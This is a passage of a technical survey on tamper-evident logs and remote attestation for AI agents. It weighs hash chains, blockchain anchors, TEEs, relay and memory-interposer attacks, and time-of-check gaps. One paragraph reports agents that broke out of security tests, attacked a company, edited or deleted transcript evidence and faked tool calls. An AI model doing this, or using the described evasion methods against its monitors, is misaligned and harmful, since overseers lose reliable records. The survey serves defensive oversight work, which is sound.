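| Signed summary | The signing key's holder | The signer's public key | If recipients compare summaries |
| Trusted timestamp | The timestamp authority | Which authority to use | If recipients compare tokens |
| Transparency log | The log's operator and its monitors | Which log to use | If both versions are in the same log and monitors compare roots |
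| Public blockchain | That the network stays available and does not reverse accepted entries | Which account belongs to the recorder | If both versions use that account |

#### Are blockchains worth the trouble?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for blockchains because the parties to a dispute need not have chosen a neutral intermediary in advance. The other anchors require prior agreement on whose key or service to trust. This matters when an agent from one organisation delegates work to an agent from another, and the two organisations first deal with each other after something has gone wrong. A public ledger also survives if the operator goes out of business.

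The cost of anchoring depends heavily on the ledger. The team measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network and projected costs from assumed prices. With one anchor per 100 events, 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network that bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum. At those rates, anchoring each of the invoice company's sixty entries separately would cost about 14 cents in total on the cheaper network, or $413 on the main one.

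The blockchain stores only a fingerprint of the log, so if the company loses the log and has no other copy, the anchor shows that a log existed but not what it contained. Cheaper networks often rely on a single computer to order transactions, and the agent's actions may go unanchored while that computer is down. An operator can also delay an anchor on purpose to edit the log first, unless somebody watches for late anchors.

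Brömme also identifies two limits on what the ledger's timestamps and ordering can prove. An anchor at 11:00 shows that the hash existed by 11:00, but the log could be older. And when several agents submit anchors at once, their order on the ledger may depend on fees and network delays, so it doesn't establish which agent acted first. The logs therefore still need their own sequence numbers and links.

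Agent Flight Recorder's evaluation doesn't compare its blockchain with a working timestamp service or signed summary, so only its analysis of trust supports the claimed advantage. By that analysis, a blockchain is better only in some cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that cannot be overwritten is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. The invoice company and supplier 118 could name a timestamp authority in their contract.

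### The gap between an event and its seal

Until the harness seals an entry, anyone who controls the machine can change it without leaving a trace in the chain. Researchers have studied this gap most closely in operating-system audit logs. The operating system records the calls that make up an attack, queues the records and writes them to disk a little later. An intruder who gains root access before the logger seals the queued records can remove them, and the sealed log will still pass verification. Paccagnella and colleagues cite industry reports that 72% of incident-response specialists had encountered tampered logs, and they mention attack tools that gain root access and wipe the logs with one command.

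Attackers can alter records even when the gap before they are protected is very short. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) examines systems that collect records in ordinary memory and move them in batches to a protected device or a remote server. The best of them, HardLog, uses a separate audit device and leaves records exposed for 15 milliseconds. Demonstration exploits that weren't optimized for speed could alter every record in that window.

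One response, used by Nitro, is to seal each record inside the operating system's kernel before the call that produced it continues. Zhao and colleagues assume that an attacker needs slightly longer to gain root access than the kernel needs to compute one short code, but not long enough for the kernel to pass the record to a separate program. The security therefore depends partly on speed, which was a problem for earlier systems. QuickLog2 used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the program it was monitoring. Under heavy load, the existing loggers in the comparison also lost 31% to 98% of their records before they reached the log, so no seal could reveal that they were missing.

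Nitro lost almost no data in the same tests, and it performed 10 to 25 times better under stress and 2 to 10 times better on realistic work. It gives each processor core its own key and running code, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. It also shortens records before sealing them, which cut the average record from 850 bytes to 24 in one benchmark. When the team added the same cryptography to an existing fast logger, the result had nearly six times the overhead and about 35 times the data loss.

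Custos, the system that Paccagnella and colleagues built, keeps the signing key in a TEE rather than trying to replace it quickly, because an intruder with root access shouldn't be able to read it there. The TEE adds each event to a running hash as it arrives, and signs the hash only when an auditor asks. This takes far less computation than signing every event. On a network of 100 machines, Custos added 2% to 7% to the running time of demanding programs, and it could handle over a million events a second, compared with at most 1,266 for an earlier TEE-based logger on the same hardware. The machines also audit one another at random, so an intruder who erases a sealed log is likely to be caught soon afterward. But Custos cannot protect a record that an intruder removes before it reaches the TEE.

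This problem is easier to solve for agents because they act slowly. The invoice agent writes one entry a minute, so its harness can wait for a seal before it does anything else. Kodathala's gateway adds each decision to its chain before it tells the agent whether the tool call may proceed, so an intruder cannot use that call to tamper with the log before the decision is recorded. The call's result comes later, and a crash or an intruder could keep it out of the log. The log would then contain an approved request with no result, which an investigator could follow up.

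Early sealing doesn't help if the entry was false to begin with. Brömme's design responds to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of internal security tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research documented attempts by agents to edit or delete evidence in transcripts, and some successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Anchored hashes could have exposed edits made after a transcript was anchored. But the system would have logged a faked tool call like any other, and the anchor would have preserved it.

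### What agent loggers cost and what their tests cover

Sealing takes so little time and storage that it is unlikely to deter anyone who runs an agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed Agent Flight Recorder on simulated runs of 10,000 tool calls. The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Building the tree and signing the anchor took about 30 milliseconds per batch, not counting the time to send the anchor. At the median rate, the invoice run would need about 3 milliseconds of recording and 30 kilobytes of storage. By comparison, each model call in Kodathala's tests took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds. The aiAuthZ gateway needed at most 0.03 milliseconds for a complete decision, including the policy check and the database writes.

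Each event in Agent Flight Recorder has fields for details including the proposed action, the approval, what ran and what changed, along with hashes of the agent's program and its tools' code. If someone had replaced the lookup tool's program at 10:37, entry 38 would have contained a new hash. But the culprit replaced a configuration file, which those hashes may not cover. The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design, partly because some AI providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator who wants to see the plans an agent rejected, as the Singapore Consensus recommends, would need another source.

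Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant one. The team planted the failures and wrote the queries itself, so the benefit might be smaller in a real investigation.

To test detection, the team edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last two. The chain alone exposed every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final event because no later event contained that event's hash. Adding the batch trees exposed these changes too, provided the checker had the committed hashes. Split views went undetected at all ten positions until the team added the blockchain anchor, which exposed all of them.

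Other tests report perfect scores. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, describes a system that logs people's decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. Its log is a chain of keyed codes. Fernandez made five kinds of edit to logs of ten entries, 100 times each:

- changing a field in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
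- replacing an entry's code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and copying the forged code into the second entry, so that the two appear to link up

The verifier detected all 500. *AuditWeave* reports the same for 2,000 trials, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries.

As *AuditWeave* acknowledges, these scores are expected from the mathematics. The trials are useful for finding programming errors, but repeating them adds little, because a verifier that detects a missing middle entry once will almost certainly detect it the next 99 times.

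The choice of edits matters much more than the number of trials. Fernandez's attacker never has the key needed to rebuild the chain, never shows different versions of the log to different auditors, and never cuts entries off the end. A ten-entry log shortened to seven would pass the chain check unless the verifier knew how many entries to expect. Every trial also begins with a correctly sealed log, so the results don't apply to entries falsified before sealing.

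*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a paper on agents that look for security holes, describes a more demanding set of planned tests. These include truncating the log and rebuilding the whole chain. The paper predicts that the log will pass the rebuild test only with anchoring switched on.

Operators can easily leave out the anchor. Kodathala's gateway can output its latest hash, but the operator has to store it outside the gateway. BioFirewall can connect to an outside store but doesn't run one. A company could install either system and pass every test on Fernandez's list without setting up an anchor.

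## How can an outsider check what an agent is running on?

If someone replaces the invoice company's harness with a doctored copy the night before the run, the copy can write false entries and seal them correctly. The company's bank might therefore want to know what software is running before it accepts payment orders from the agent. The bank can't rely on the software's own report, since a doctored harness can send the approved harness's hash. With remote attestation, the machine instead hashes each piece of software before starting it, and the hardware signs the result.

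### Measuring software before it runs

A computer starts in stages. The IETF's example has three: a small program in read-only memory, a bootloader, and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it. The bootloader records the kernel's hash before the kernel runs because a doctored kernel that was already running could supply a false hash of itself.

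The hashes go into a register that software can extend but not overwrite. To extend it, the hardware combines the old value with the new measurement, m:

R_new = H(R_old || m)

This is the same construction as a hash chain. Suppose the register starts at zero when the machine is switched on, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the hashes of the bootloader, the kernel and the harness. The register then takes these values:

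- R₁ = H(0 || m₁)
- R₂ = H(R₁ || m₂)
- R₃ = H(R₂ || m₃)

A tampered-with kernel changes m₂, and therefore R₂ and R₃. Once running, the kernel can add more measurements, but to return the register to the approved value it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is infeasible. Only a restart clears the register, and measurement then begins again from the first stage. The machine also keeps a list of the individual measurements, so a checker can recompute the register from the list and see which stage differs.

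On many computers the register is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. The TPM relies on each stage to send it hashes, so a malicious first stage could send the approved bootloader's hash and then start a different bootloader. No earlier stage measures the first one, so manufacturers usually put it where software cannot change it, and the checker has to trust the manufacturer. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

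On a rented server, the company would probably run the harness in a virtual machine inside a TEE. The main products for this are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. An older Intel product, SGX, protects individual programs. When a TDX virtual machine starts, Intel's trusted firmware records a hash of the machine's initial state, called the launch measurement. The cloud provider's software takes no part in this measurement, so the bank doesn't have to trust that software.

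### A signed report with a fresh number

At 10:00 the check goes like this:

1. The checker sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The processor produces a report containing the nonce, the launch measurement, the firmware versions and whether debugging is switched on. It signs the report with a key specific to that chip.
3. The checker verifies the signature, using certificates from the chip's maker, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
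4. The checker compares the other contents with the values it expects.

Without the nonce, an intruder could tamper with the machine and resend a report from the day before. A timestamp would also reveal an old report, but only if the clock is trustworthy, and the IETF notes that many TEEs have no clock of their own. For many machines, a central service can instead periodically send out a new identifier, and every report includes the latest one.

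A nonce shows when the processor signed the report, not when it took the measurements. A report signed at 10:00 can contain a launch measurement from three weeks earlier.

The comparison in the last step sometimes accepts a range of values. Firmware, for example, usually has to be at or above a minimum version, so that nobody can reinstall an old release with a known vulnerability. Debugging has to be off because it can let the host read the memory that the TEE protects.

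RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture, names the parties to this exchange. The agent's machine is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party, here the bank, uses the result to decide whether to accept payment orders. The verifier gets the expected hashes from a reference value provider, such as the harness's developer, and assurances about the hardware from an endorser, usually the chip's maker.

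Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that result to the bank. It can show the same result to other relying parties, though the result will be older each time. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. This may reveal details of the company's systems to the bank.

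### Checking the platform and the image

Passing attestation can prove very little about a machine. Spina and colleagues' framework has three layers, but they allow a profile that checks only the first. A machine can pass that check while running a doctored harness, as long as the harness runs inside a real TEE.

The first layer, platform evidence, covers the hardware report, startup measurements, minimum firmware versions and debugging status. The check either passes or fails, with no intermediate warning, and a failure immediately ends trust in the machine.

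Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. A GPU that supports confidential computing produces a separate report, signed with a key from the GPU's maker. A valid processor report and a valid GPU report could come from two different computers, so the framework links them. The GPU's nonce must be calculated from the same inputs as the processor's, such as the verifier's random number, and the verifier repeats the calculation. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight GPU reports, and the whole server fails if any of them fails. If the invoice company reaches its model over the internet, the GPUs are in another machine, and a report from the company's server doesn't cover them.

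The second layer, image evidence, covers the software inside the TEE. Companies often package programs as containers, which include the files a program needs to run. The invoice company's harness and lookup tool could each be one. The framework asks for several kinds of evidence about them:

- a hash of each container's image, the package from which it starts
- a signature from whoever built the image
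- the kernel's list of the programs and libraries that it loaded at startup
- a signed software bill of materials, which lists the components and their versions

The verifier checks that every declared component is present in the declared version and that the machine has loaded nothing else. Any mismatch is a failure, so the check would reveal the harness that someone swapped overnight or an extra container that someone added beside it.

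Spina and colleagues recommend making the agent's work depend on passing the check. A key service releases the keys for the company's data only after the machine passes, and withdraws them if the machine later fails. A server with the doctored harness then couldn't decrypt the supplier database. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, distinguishes what code was loaded from whether that code is correct. Attestation addresses only the first, so approved software can pass and still be faulty.

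### What the relying party has to trust

The bank also has to decide whose signature to accept. Spina and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trust anchor by who stands between the chip and the relying party.

| Trust anchor | How the evidence reaches the bank | What the bank has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, silicon-rooted | The chip's certificates lead directly to its maker's public root certificate | The chip maker's keys and certificates |
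| Type B, provider-mediated | The cloud provider does part of the verification, usually returning a signed token | The chip maker, and the cloud provider as operator of that service |
| Type C, vendor-service-mediated | An online service run by the chip maker issues the evidence | The chip maker, both as manufacturer and as operator of the service |

One machine can mix these types of evidence, such as Type A for its processor and Type C for its GPU. The framework doesn't rank them, but it requires operators to disclose which they use. A company that already trusts its cloud provider may reasonably accept Type B. The bank might insist on Type A because it did not choose the provider. A token from the provider is weak evidence if the bank suspects someone who works there.

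Type A still requires a lot of trust in one manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a user of SEV-SNP trusts AMD not to have built backdoors into the chip, to keep its root keys safe, to supply authentic certificates, and to write firmware for the chip's security processor that nobody can exploit.

The last of these assumptions has already failed for one generation of processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan chips. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor, then exploited weak access controls to read the secret seed behind the key that signs attestation reports. Spina and colleagues list this kind of key as "not extractable". Anyone with a chip's seed should be able to sign reports as that chip, and the certificates would still lead to AMD's root.

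### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A report can be authentic, fresh and correct but describe a different machine from the one the bank is connected to. Suppose an intruder mounts a relay attack by setting up a rogue server with a doctored harness, and the bank's system connects to it by mistake. The rogue server forwards the bank's nonce to the company's approved machine, which signs a report, and the rogue server passes that report back to the bank. The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct, so the bank begins accepting payment orders from the intruder.

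The usual defense is to bind the report to the connection. Most encrypted internet connections use the TLS protocol, which opens with a handshake where the server proves that it holds a private key. The approved machine generates this key inside its TEE and puts a hash of the matching public key in its attestation report. The bank hashes the public key it received in the handshake and checks that the result matches the hash in the report. If the rogue server presents its own public key, the hashes won't match, and if it presents the approved machine's public key, it can't complete the handshake because it doesn't have the private key.

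Spina and colleagues require this binding whenever an outsider relies on a report. Yet it protects the bank only while the private key remains secret. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which reproduces a public vulnerability record, describes such a weakness in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. Cocos AI's attestation reports covered a temporary TLS key but not the particular connection, so an attacker who extracted that key could divert a client's connection while the attestation still passed.

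The problem affects more than one product. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection and found that none prevented relay attacks. The affected systems included Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Sardar says in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the security firm Trail of Bits missed the attacks in an extensive review of Meta's system.

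Much of the argument is now about when to deliver the attestation report. Many systems deliver it during the TLS handshake. Willems, Brighindi and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, argue that this fails even when the attacker has no physical access. Sardar concludes that attestation during the handshake may never be able to bind a report strongly to the data that follows. He proposes attestation afterward, when the two sides share secrets unique to that connection and the report can cover a value derived from them. Spina and colleagues treat attestation after the handshake as proven secure against relay attacks. But Sardar says the analysis of the new proposal is still under way, so a cautious bank would not yet consider the question settled.

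#### When something sits between the bank and the machine

Even a sound binding fails if another computer decrypts the traffic on the way. Companies commonly place load balancers, web firewalls or content delivery networks in front of their servers. Many of these end the bank's encrypted connection, inspect the request and open a second encrypted connection to the server. The bank then sees the intermediary's public key, which cannot match the one in the machine's report. Spina and colleagues say that this constraint affects the majority of real deployments, and they offer three ways around it:

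- **Pass the connection through.** A simpler load balancer can forward encrypted traffic without opening it. This preserves the binding, but the company can no longer inspect or route requests by their content at that point.
- **Add an inner channel.** The bank and the TEE set up a second layer of encryption inside the first, and the report covers the inner key. Some companies already use this method in production, but it has no standard yet.
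- **Attest the intermediary as well.** The bank has an ordinary encrypted connection to the intermediary, which has an attested connection to the server. The bank has to trust that the intermediary works correctly.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

The most serious objection to attestation is that it depends on the TEE protecting its secrets, and researchers repeatedly broke TEEs in 2025 and 2026. Several attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its socket.

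Server TEEs encrypt their memory, but their designers gave up some protections to cover the large amounts of memory that servers use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies one weakness behind two of the attacks: encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The processor also cannot check whether a piece of encrypted memory is the latest version.

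In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited the first weakness with equipment that cost under $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, which let them sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia GPU report as their own. On AMD hardware, they extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine. This matters for sealed logs too, because a harness might keep its sealing key in such a virtual machine.

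In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used the second weakness to forge a measurement. Their interposer, built from $159 of parts, drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate virtual machine. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. If someone did this to the invoice company's server, the bank would receive a correct signature, its own nonce and the approved hash from a machine running a doctored harness.

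Other attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can use software to read and change AMD's protected virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes software that reads protected data left in AMD processors' caches. An earlier physical attack, Battering RAM, used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the researchers' university.

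| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | Limited physical access | Read or altered protected data |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the host's software | Extracted secret keys |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | One brief physical visit and control of the host's software | Forged a TDX launch measurement |
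| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Forged valid reports |
| SKYFALL | AMD SEV-SNP | Privileged software on the host | Read protected data |
| The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | Extracted the seed of the attestation key |

The chip makers have mostly declined to treat the physical attacks as flaws. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm all considered Battering RAM outside the threats their products address. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the later attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. By contrast, AMD assigned SKYFALL an official vulnerability number. Software flaws can often be patched, and a verifier can then require the patched version. Memory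 encryption is harder to change. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update cannot fix it in current processors.

How much this weakens a report depends on who has physical access to the machine. An intruder working over the internet cannot install an interposer, so attestation still makes tampering much harder for them, except through the software attacks. A data center technician, or someone who handles the server during shipping, could install one in minutes. If the company runs the agent on a server in its own office and the bank suspects the company, a passing report is poor evidence because the company has unlimited physical access to the server.

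Some proposals therefore add evidence of where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to show that a protected virtual machine is running in a data center, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its machines. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. The IETF had already described a version of this in RFC 9334, where an owner endorses only its own devices because anyone who physically possesses a device could attack it. These measures would make an attack harder, but the bank would again have to trust the data center's operator and its guards, which customers adopted TEEs largely to avoid.

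### What the 10:00 check covers

Suppose the bank checks both layers at 10:00 and everything passes. Unless someone has broken the TEE, the bank can conclude that the machine started from the approved image, with acceptable firmware and debugging switched off, and that it loaded the approved harness and tools. If the binding is sound, the bank is also connected to that machine. If the approved image contained the lookup tool's configuration file, the tool started with that file.

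The bank still doesn't know what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues make this point about credentials that a service issues to a running program after attestation. These credentials establish that a trusted process is on the connection, but they don't guarantee what it will do next.

The bank also doesn't know how long the machine will stay in the state it reported. The IETF acknowledges that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. If someone replaces the configuration file at 10:37, the report from 10:00, which was accurate at the time, still has a valid signature but no longer describes the machine.

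A new report requested at 10:45 would probably also pass. It would contain a new nonce, but the launch measurement describes how the virtual machine started, and each container's hash describes the package that container started from. Replacing a file that the running tool reads changes neither value.

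## How can it be shown that nothing changed between checks?

Suppose the invoice company hashes the lookup tool's configuration file at the start of the run and again during it. If the hash matches at 10:36, the bank knows which file was in place at 10:36, but not which file the tool reads at 10:37. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the file can change after the check but before the tool uses it.

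*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with sensors that measure a city's electricity use. Malware can falsify the readings for most of a billing period and restore the approved software just before the scheduled attestation. Keeping the schedule secret may not help, because malware on the sensor can detect the attestation request when it arrives over the network and erase itself before the software measurement begins.

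One response is to check immediately before use. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* makes its comparisons just before the harness calls the model, rather than on a timetable. The lookup tool could go further by reading its configuration file into memory, hashing that copy and then using the same copy, so that swapping the file between the check and the use would have no effect. But the result is then only as trustworthy as the program that does the checking. The checks in *ATI* run in the same process as the agent's own code, produce no signed evidence, and don't measure the program files or the machine. If the agent passes its request to an agent in another organisation, the second agent isn't checked. The bank needs evidence that it can verify from outside and that covers the time between reports.

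### Sampling at intervals

The simplest approach is to measure often. In ERASMUS, a design for small unattended devices, the device measures itself on a timetable and stores the results until a verifier collects them. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, define the measurement at time t as

Mₜ = (t, H(memₜ), MAC_K(t, H(memₜ)))

where memₜ is the content of the device's memory and K is a key that the device shares with the verifier. Ordinary software on the device can't read K. Malware can therefore delete or reorder the stored results but can't forge one, and a missing result is itself a sign of tampering.

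The interval between measurements determines which changes can go undetected. The verifier learns of the others only when it next collects the results, so collecting more often shortens the delay. On a test board, measuring 10 megabytes of memory took 286 milliseconds, while handing over stored results took 0.015 milliseconds. Frequent collection therefore adds very little time.

If the company hashes the configuration file every 60 seconds and someone makes a lasting change at 10:37, the next check will find it within 60 seconds. The agent handles about one invoice a minute, so one payment may go to the wrong account first. If the culprit restores the file after 20 seconds, a check finds the change only if it falls within those 20 seconds. The probability of that is 20/60, or 1/3, if the swap is timed independently of the checks. A single lookup might need the altered file for only two seconds,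 and the probability would then be 1/30. If the culprit made ten separate 20-second swaps at random times, the probability that the checks would miss all of them is only (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%.

A culprit who knows the timetable can avoid detection by making the swap just after a check and reversing it before the next. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, which the device derives from its secret key so that malware can't predict them. A culprit who can tell when a check has just happened is still safe for the length of the shortest permitted interval. If the intervals vary evenly between 10 and 110 seconds, which keeps the average at 60, that gives the culprit ten safe seconds, and a 20-second swap that starts immediately has only a 10% chance of overlapping the next check. Malware must also be unable to change the device's clock. Otherwise it could discard an incriminating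 measurement, set the clock back and let the device produce a clean one for the same time.

Checking more often helps, and a server can easily hash one small file every second. But De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that no series of checks meets their formal definition of security against this problem. They also argue that checking often enough to come close could leave a small device little time for its actual work.

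### Records that accumulate

A cumulative measurement records each change when it happens, so undoing the change later doesn't remove the evidence. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) works this way. The kernel hashes each program or library as it loads, before it runs. The kernel then adds the hash to a list and extends a protected register, using the same formula as measured boot.

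Suppose the register holds R at 10:37, and someone launches a doctored lookup program whose hash is x. The register now holds

R′ = H(R || x)

Twenty seconds later the culprit stops the program and deletes it. A hash of the files on disk at 10:38 would match the approved values, but the register would still contain R′ or a value computed from it. The culprit could remove x from the list, but then recomputing the register from the list would give a different value. Only a restart clears the register, and a verifier would notice the restart.

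This works only for changes that the kernel measures. IMA's usual rules cover programs, but the file that someone replaces at 10:37 is a configuration file. Administrators can extend the rules to data files, and the kernel then records the altered file's hash when the tool opens it. Even then, an intruder who changes a running program's memory without loading anything leaves no entry in the log.

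De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues designed a different kind of record, called RATA, which covers program memory directly. A small hardware component stores the time of the latest change to that memory in a protected place, and every attestation report includes it. Malware that erases itself changes the memory again, which updates the stored time. After a 20-second swap that began at 10:37:05, the report would show 10:37:25. The verifier would know that the memory had changed, but not what the change was. If the time is the same as in the last report, the device doesn't need to hash its memory again, which saves a lot of computation. The team built RATA for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, so the invoice company couldn't switch it on today.

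The table compares the two main approaches, assuming that both cover the configuration file.

| Change to the file | Hash every 60 seconds | Cumulative record |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting, from 10:37 | Found within 60 seconds | Recorded when the tool opens the file |
| Reversed after 20 seconds, at a random moment | Found with probability 1/3 | Recorded if the tool opened the file in that time |
| Reversed after 20 seconds, begun just after a check | Missed | Recorded if the tool opened the file in that time |
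| Ten 20-second swaps at random moments | At least one found with probability 98% | Recorded each time the tool opened the altered file |

The condition in the last column costs the company little, because an altered file that no program opens can't redirect a payment.

Both approaches fail if the intruder controls the program that takes the measurements. The usual solution is to arrange the system in layers, with the better-protected layers measuring the ones above them. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, models how corruption, measurement and reporting depend on one another in such systems. The order of events matters because, if the kernel checks the measuring program only after that program has checked the harness, an intruder could corrupt the measuring program, obtain a false result and restore that program before the kernel checks it.

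A harness can also need protection from code in its own process. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) addresses programs that are sound at first but compromised later, for example when an intruder exploits a bug. Its design puts the measuring code and its records in a region of memory that the rest of the program can't write to. It also blocks several indirect routes into that region, such as interrupting the measuring code and resuming with its permissions. This keeps a compromised program from altering the measurements of what it did, though it doesn't prevent the program from misbehaving.

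### What MITRE's runtime layer examines

The third layer of the MITRE framework combines samples with records of events. Spina and colleagues call for hashing the kernel's system call table, which lists the functions that programs can ask the kernel to perform, and a similar table for interrupts. The monitoring software also compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list. A more thorough service can examine how structures in kernel memory relate to one another, to find rootkits (malware that hides by altering the operating system) that the hashes miss. Most of these checks are samples, so an intruder could alter a table and restore it between two checks without being detected.

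Evidence about applications consists mainly of events, so even a program that runs for two seconds leaves a record that it started. The framework uses IMA's entries for newly loaded programs and compares every new process and outgoing connection with lists of what the operator expects. It also compares each process's pattern of system calls with a learned baseline.

This layer might expose the replacement at 10:37 even if nobody measures the configuration file. If the culprit logs in and runs a copy command, the command starts a new process, which probably isn't on the approved list for a server that only runs an invoice agent. But if the culprit gets the agent to overwrite the file using the agent's own file-writing tool, no new process starts, so the general sensors have nothing to detect.

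Each part of the layer returns a pass, an alert or a fail. An alert lets operators log unusual behavior while they refine the lists, without stopping the agent. A fail in any active part makes the overall verdict a fail and ends trust in the machine. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the machine rather than repairing it while it runs. The replacement must pass its own complete attestation.

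The framework has several acknowledged gaps. Kernel hooks, runtime-generated code and data-only attacks can escape its basic checks, and an intruder who keeps within the expected pattern of behavior triggers nothing. The sensors also record that a connection took place but not what it carried, so data could leave through permitted traffic. This probably matters more for a coding agent, which starts many different programs during normal work, than for the invoice agent. Operators must publish the known gaps of their chosen technique along with the verdicts.

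It is also too early to know how well the framework performs. The draft gives no detection rates and lists an open-source reference implementation as future work. Rogers (2026), in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era*, described the draft as open for public review in September. Rogers runs Invary, which helped write the framework and sells runtime checks.

### Reports every minute

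The bank receives only verdicts, in a report sent every 60 seconds by default. Each report contains the machine's identifier, the verdict, the time and a counter that increases with each report. The publisher, which sends the reports, signs each one with a key it created inside a TEE. The attestation evidence includes a hash of the matching public key, so the bank can confirm that the signing key was created inside the TEE.

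Suppose the bank accepts report 37 at 10:37:00, someone replaces the configuration file five seconds later, and the company has added that file to the measured set. The check at 10:38:00 fails and produces report 38. An intruder who wants to keep this from the bank has several options:

- **Resend report 37.** The bank rejects it, because its number is not higher than the last one accepted.
- **Change "fail" to "pass" on the way to the bank.** The signature no longer verifies.
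- **Block all reports.** At 10:39:00, twice the reporting interval after report 37, the bank stops trusting the machine. Compared with letting report 38 through, this gains the intruder one minute, or about one payment.
- **Drop report 38 and deliver a later one that passes.** The later report has a higher number, so the framework's rule against old reports doesn't exclude it. The bank would have to notice that number 38 is missing.

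The last option requires a later check to pass, for instance because the intruder has restored the original file. The framework's public log of verdicts is meant to expose this kind of omission. But the draft doesn't specify which component writes to that log. If the publisher does, a dishonest one could leave report 38 out of the log as well.

An intruder who takes over the publisher while it is running is harder to guard against, because the intruder could use the publisher's key to sign a report with a false pass. The intruder can't forge the TEE's own signatures, so the bank also has to check the TEE-signed evidence that the publisher forwards.

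If silence is treated as failure, a network fault can stop the company's payments just as an attack can. The framework doesn't guarantee availability anyway, because whoever runs the host can always switch the machine off. But they can't keep an altered machine trusted for long by withholding reports. For the same reason, Spina and colleagues recommend that credentials issued after a passed check last at most two to three reporting intervals.

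The bank can request an immediate check before an unusually large payment instead of waiting for the next scheduled one. This shortens the gap between check and use for the payments that matter most. The bank can include a nonce when it queries the machine's status so that nobody can answer with a stored reply.

Restarting the machine cancels all earlier trust in it and begins a new session with a new signing key and a reset counter.

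### Old state in a genuine machine

A verifier can start over after a restart, but the harness usually needs its old state back, including which invoices it has paid. *Chimera* (2026) calls this requirement state continuity, meaning that a program in a TEE must resume after an interruption in the same state as before. Current TEEs don't guarantee state continuity.

The TEE encrypts the program's state before storing it on the host's disk, so the host can't read or alter it. But the host can return an older copy, which decrypts correctly because it is genuine. *Chimera* gives the example of a computer that votes in a voting system, is rolled back to just before its vote, and votes again. In the invoice run, if the host restores the 10:20 state at 10:45, the harness loses its record of the payments made in between. If the log uses evolving keys, restoring the old state also brings back the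 erased key for entry 21. The harness could then write entries 21 onward a second time with valid codes. An attestation report would not reveal the rollback, because the right program is still running in a genuine TEE.

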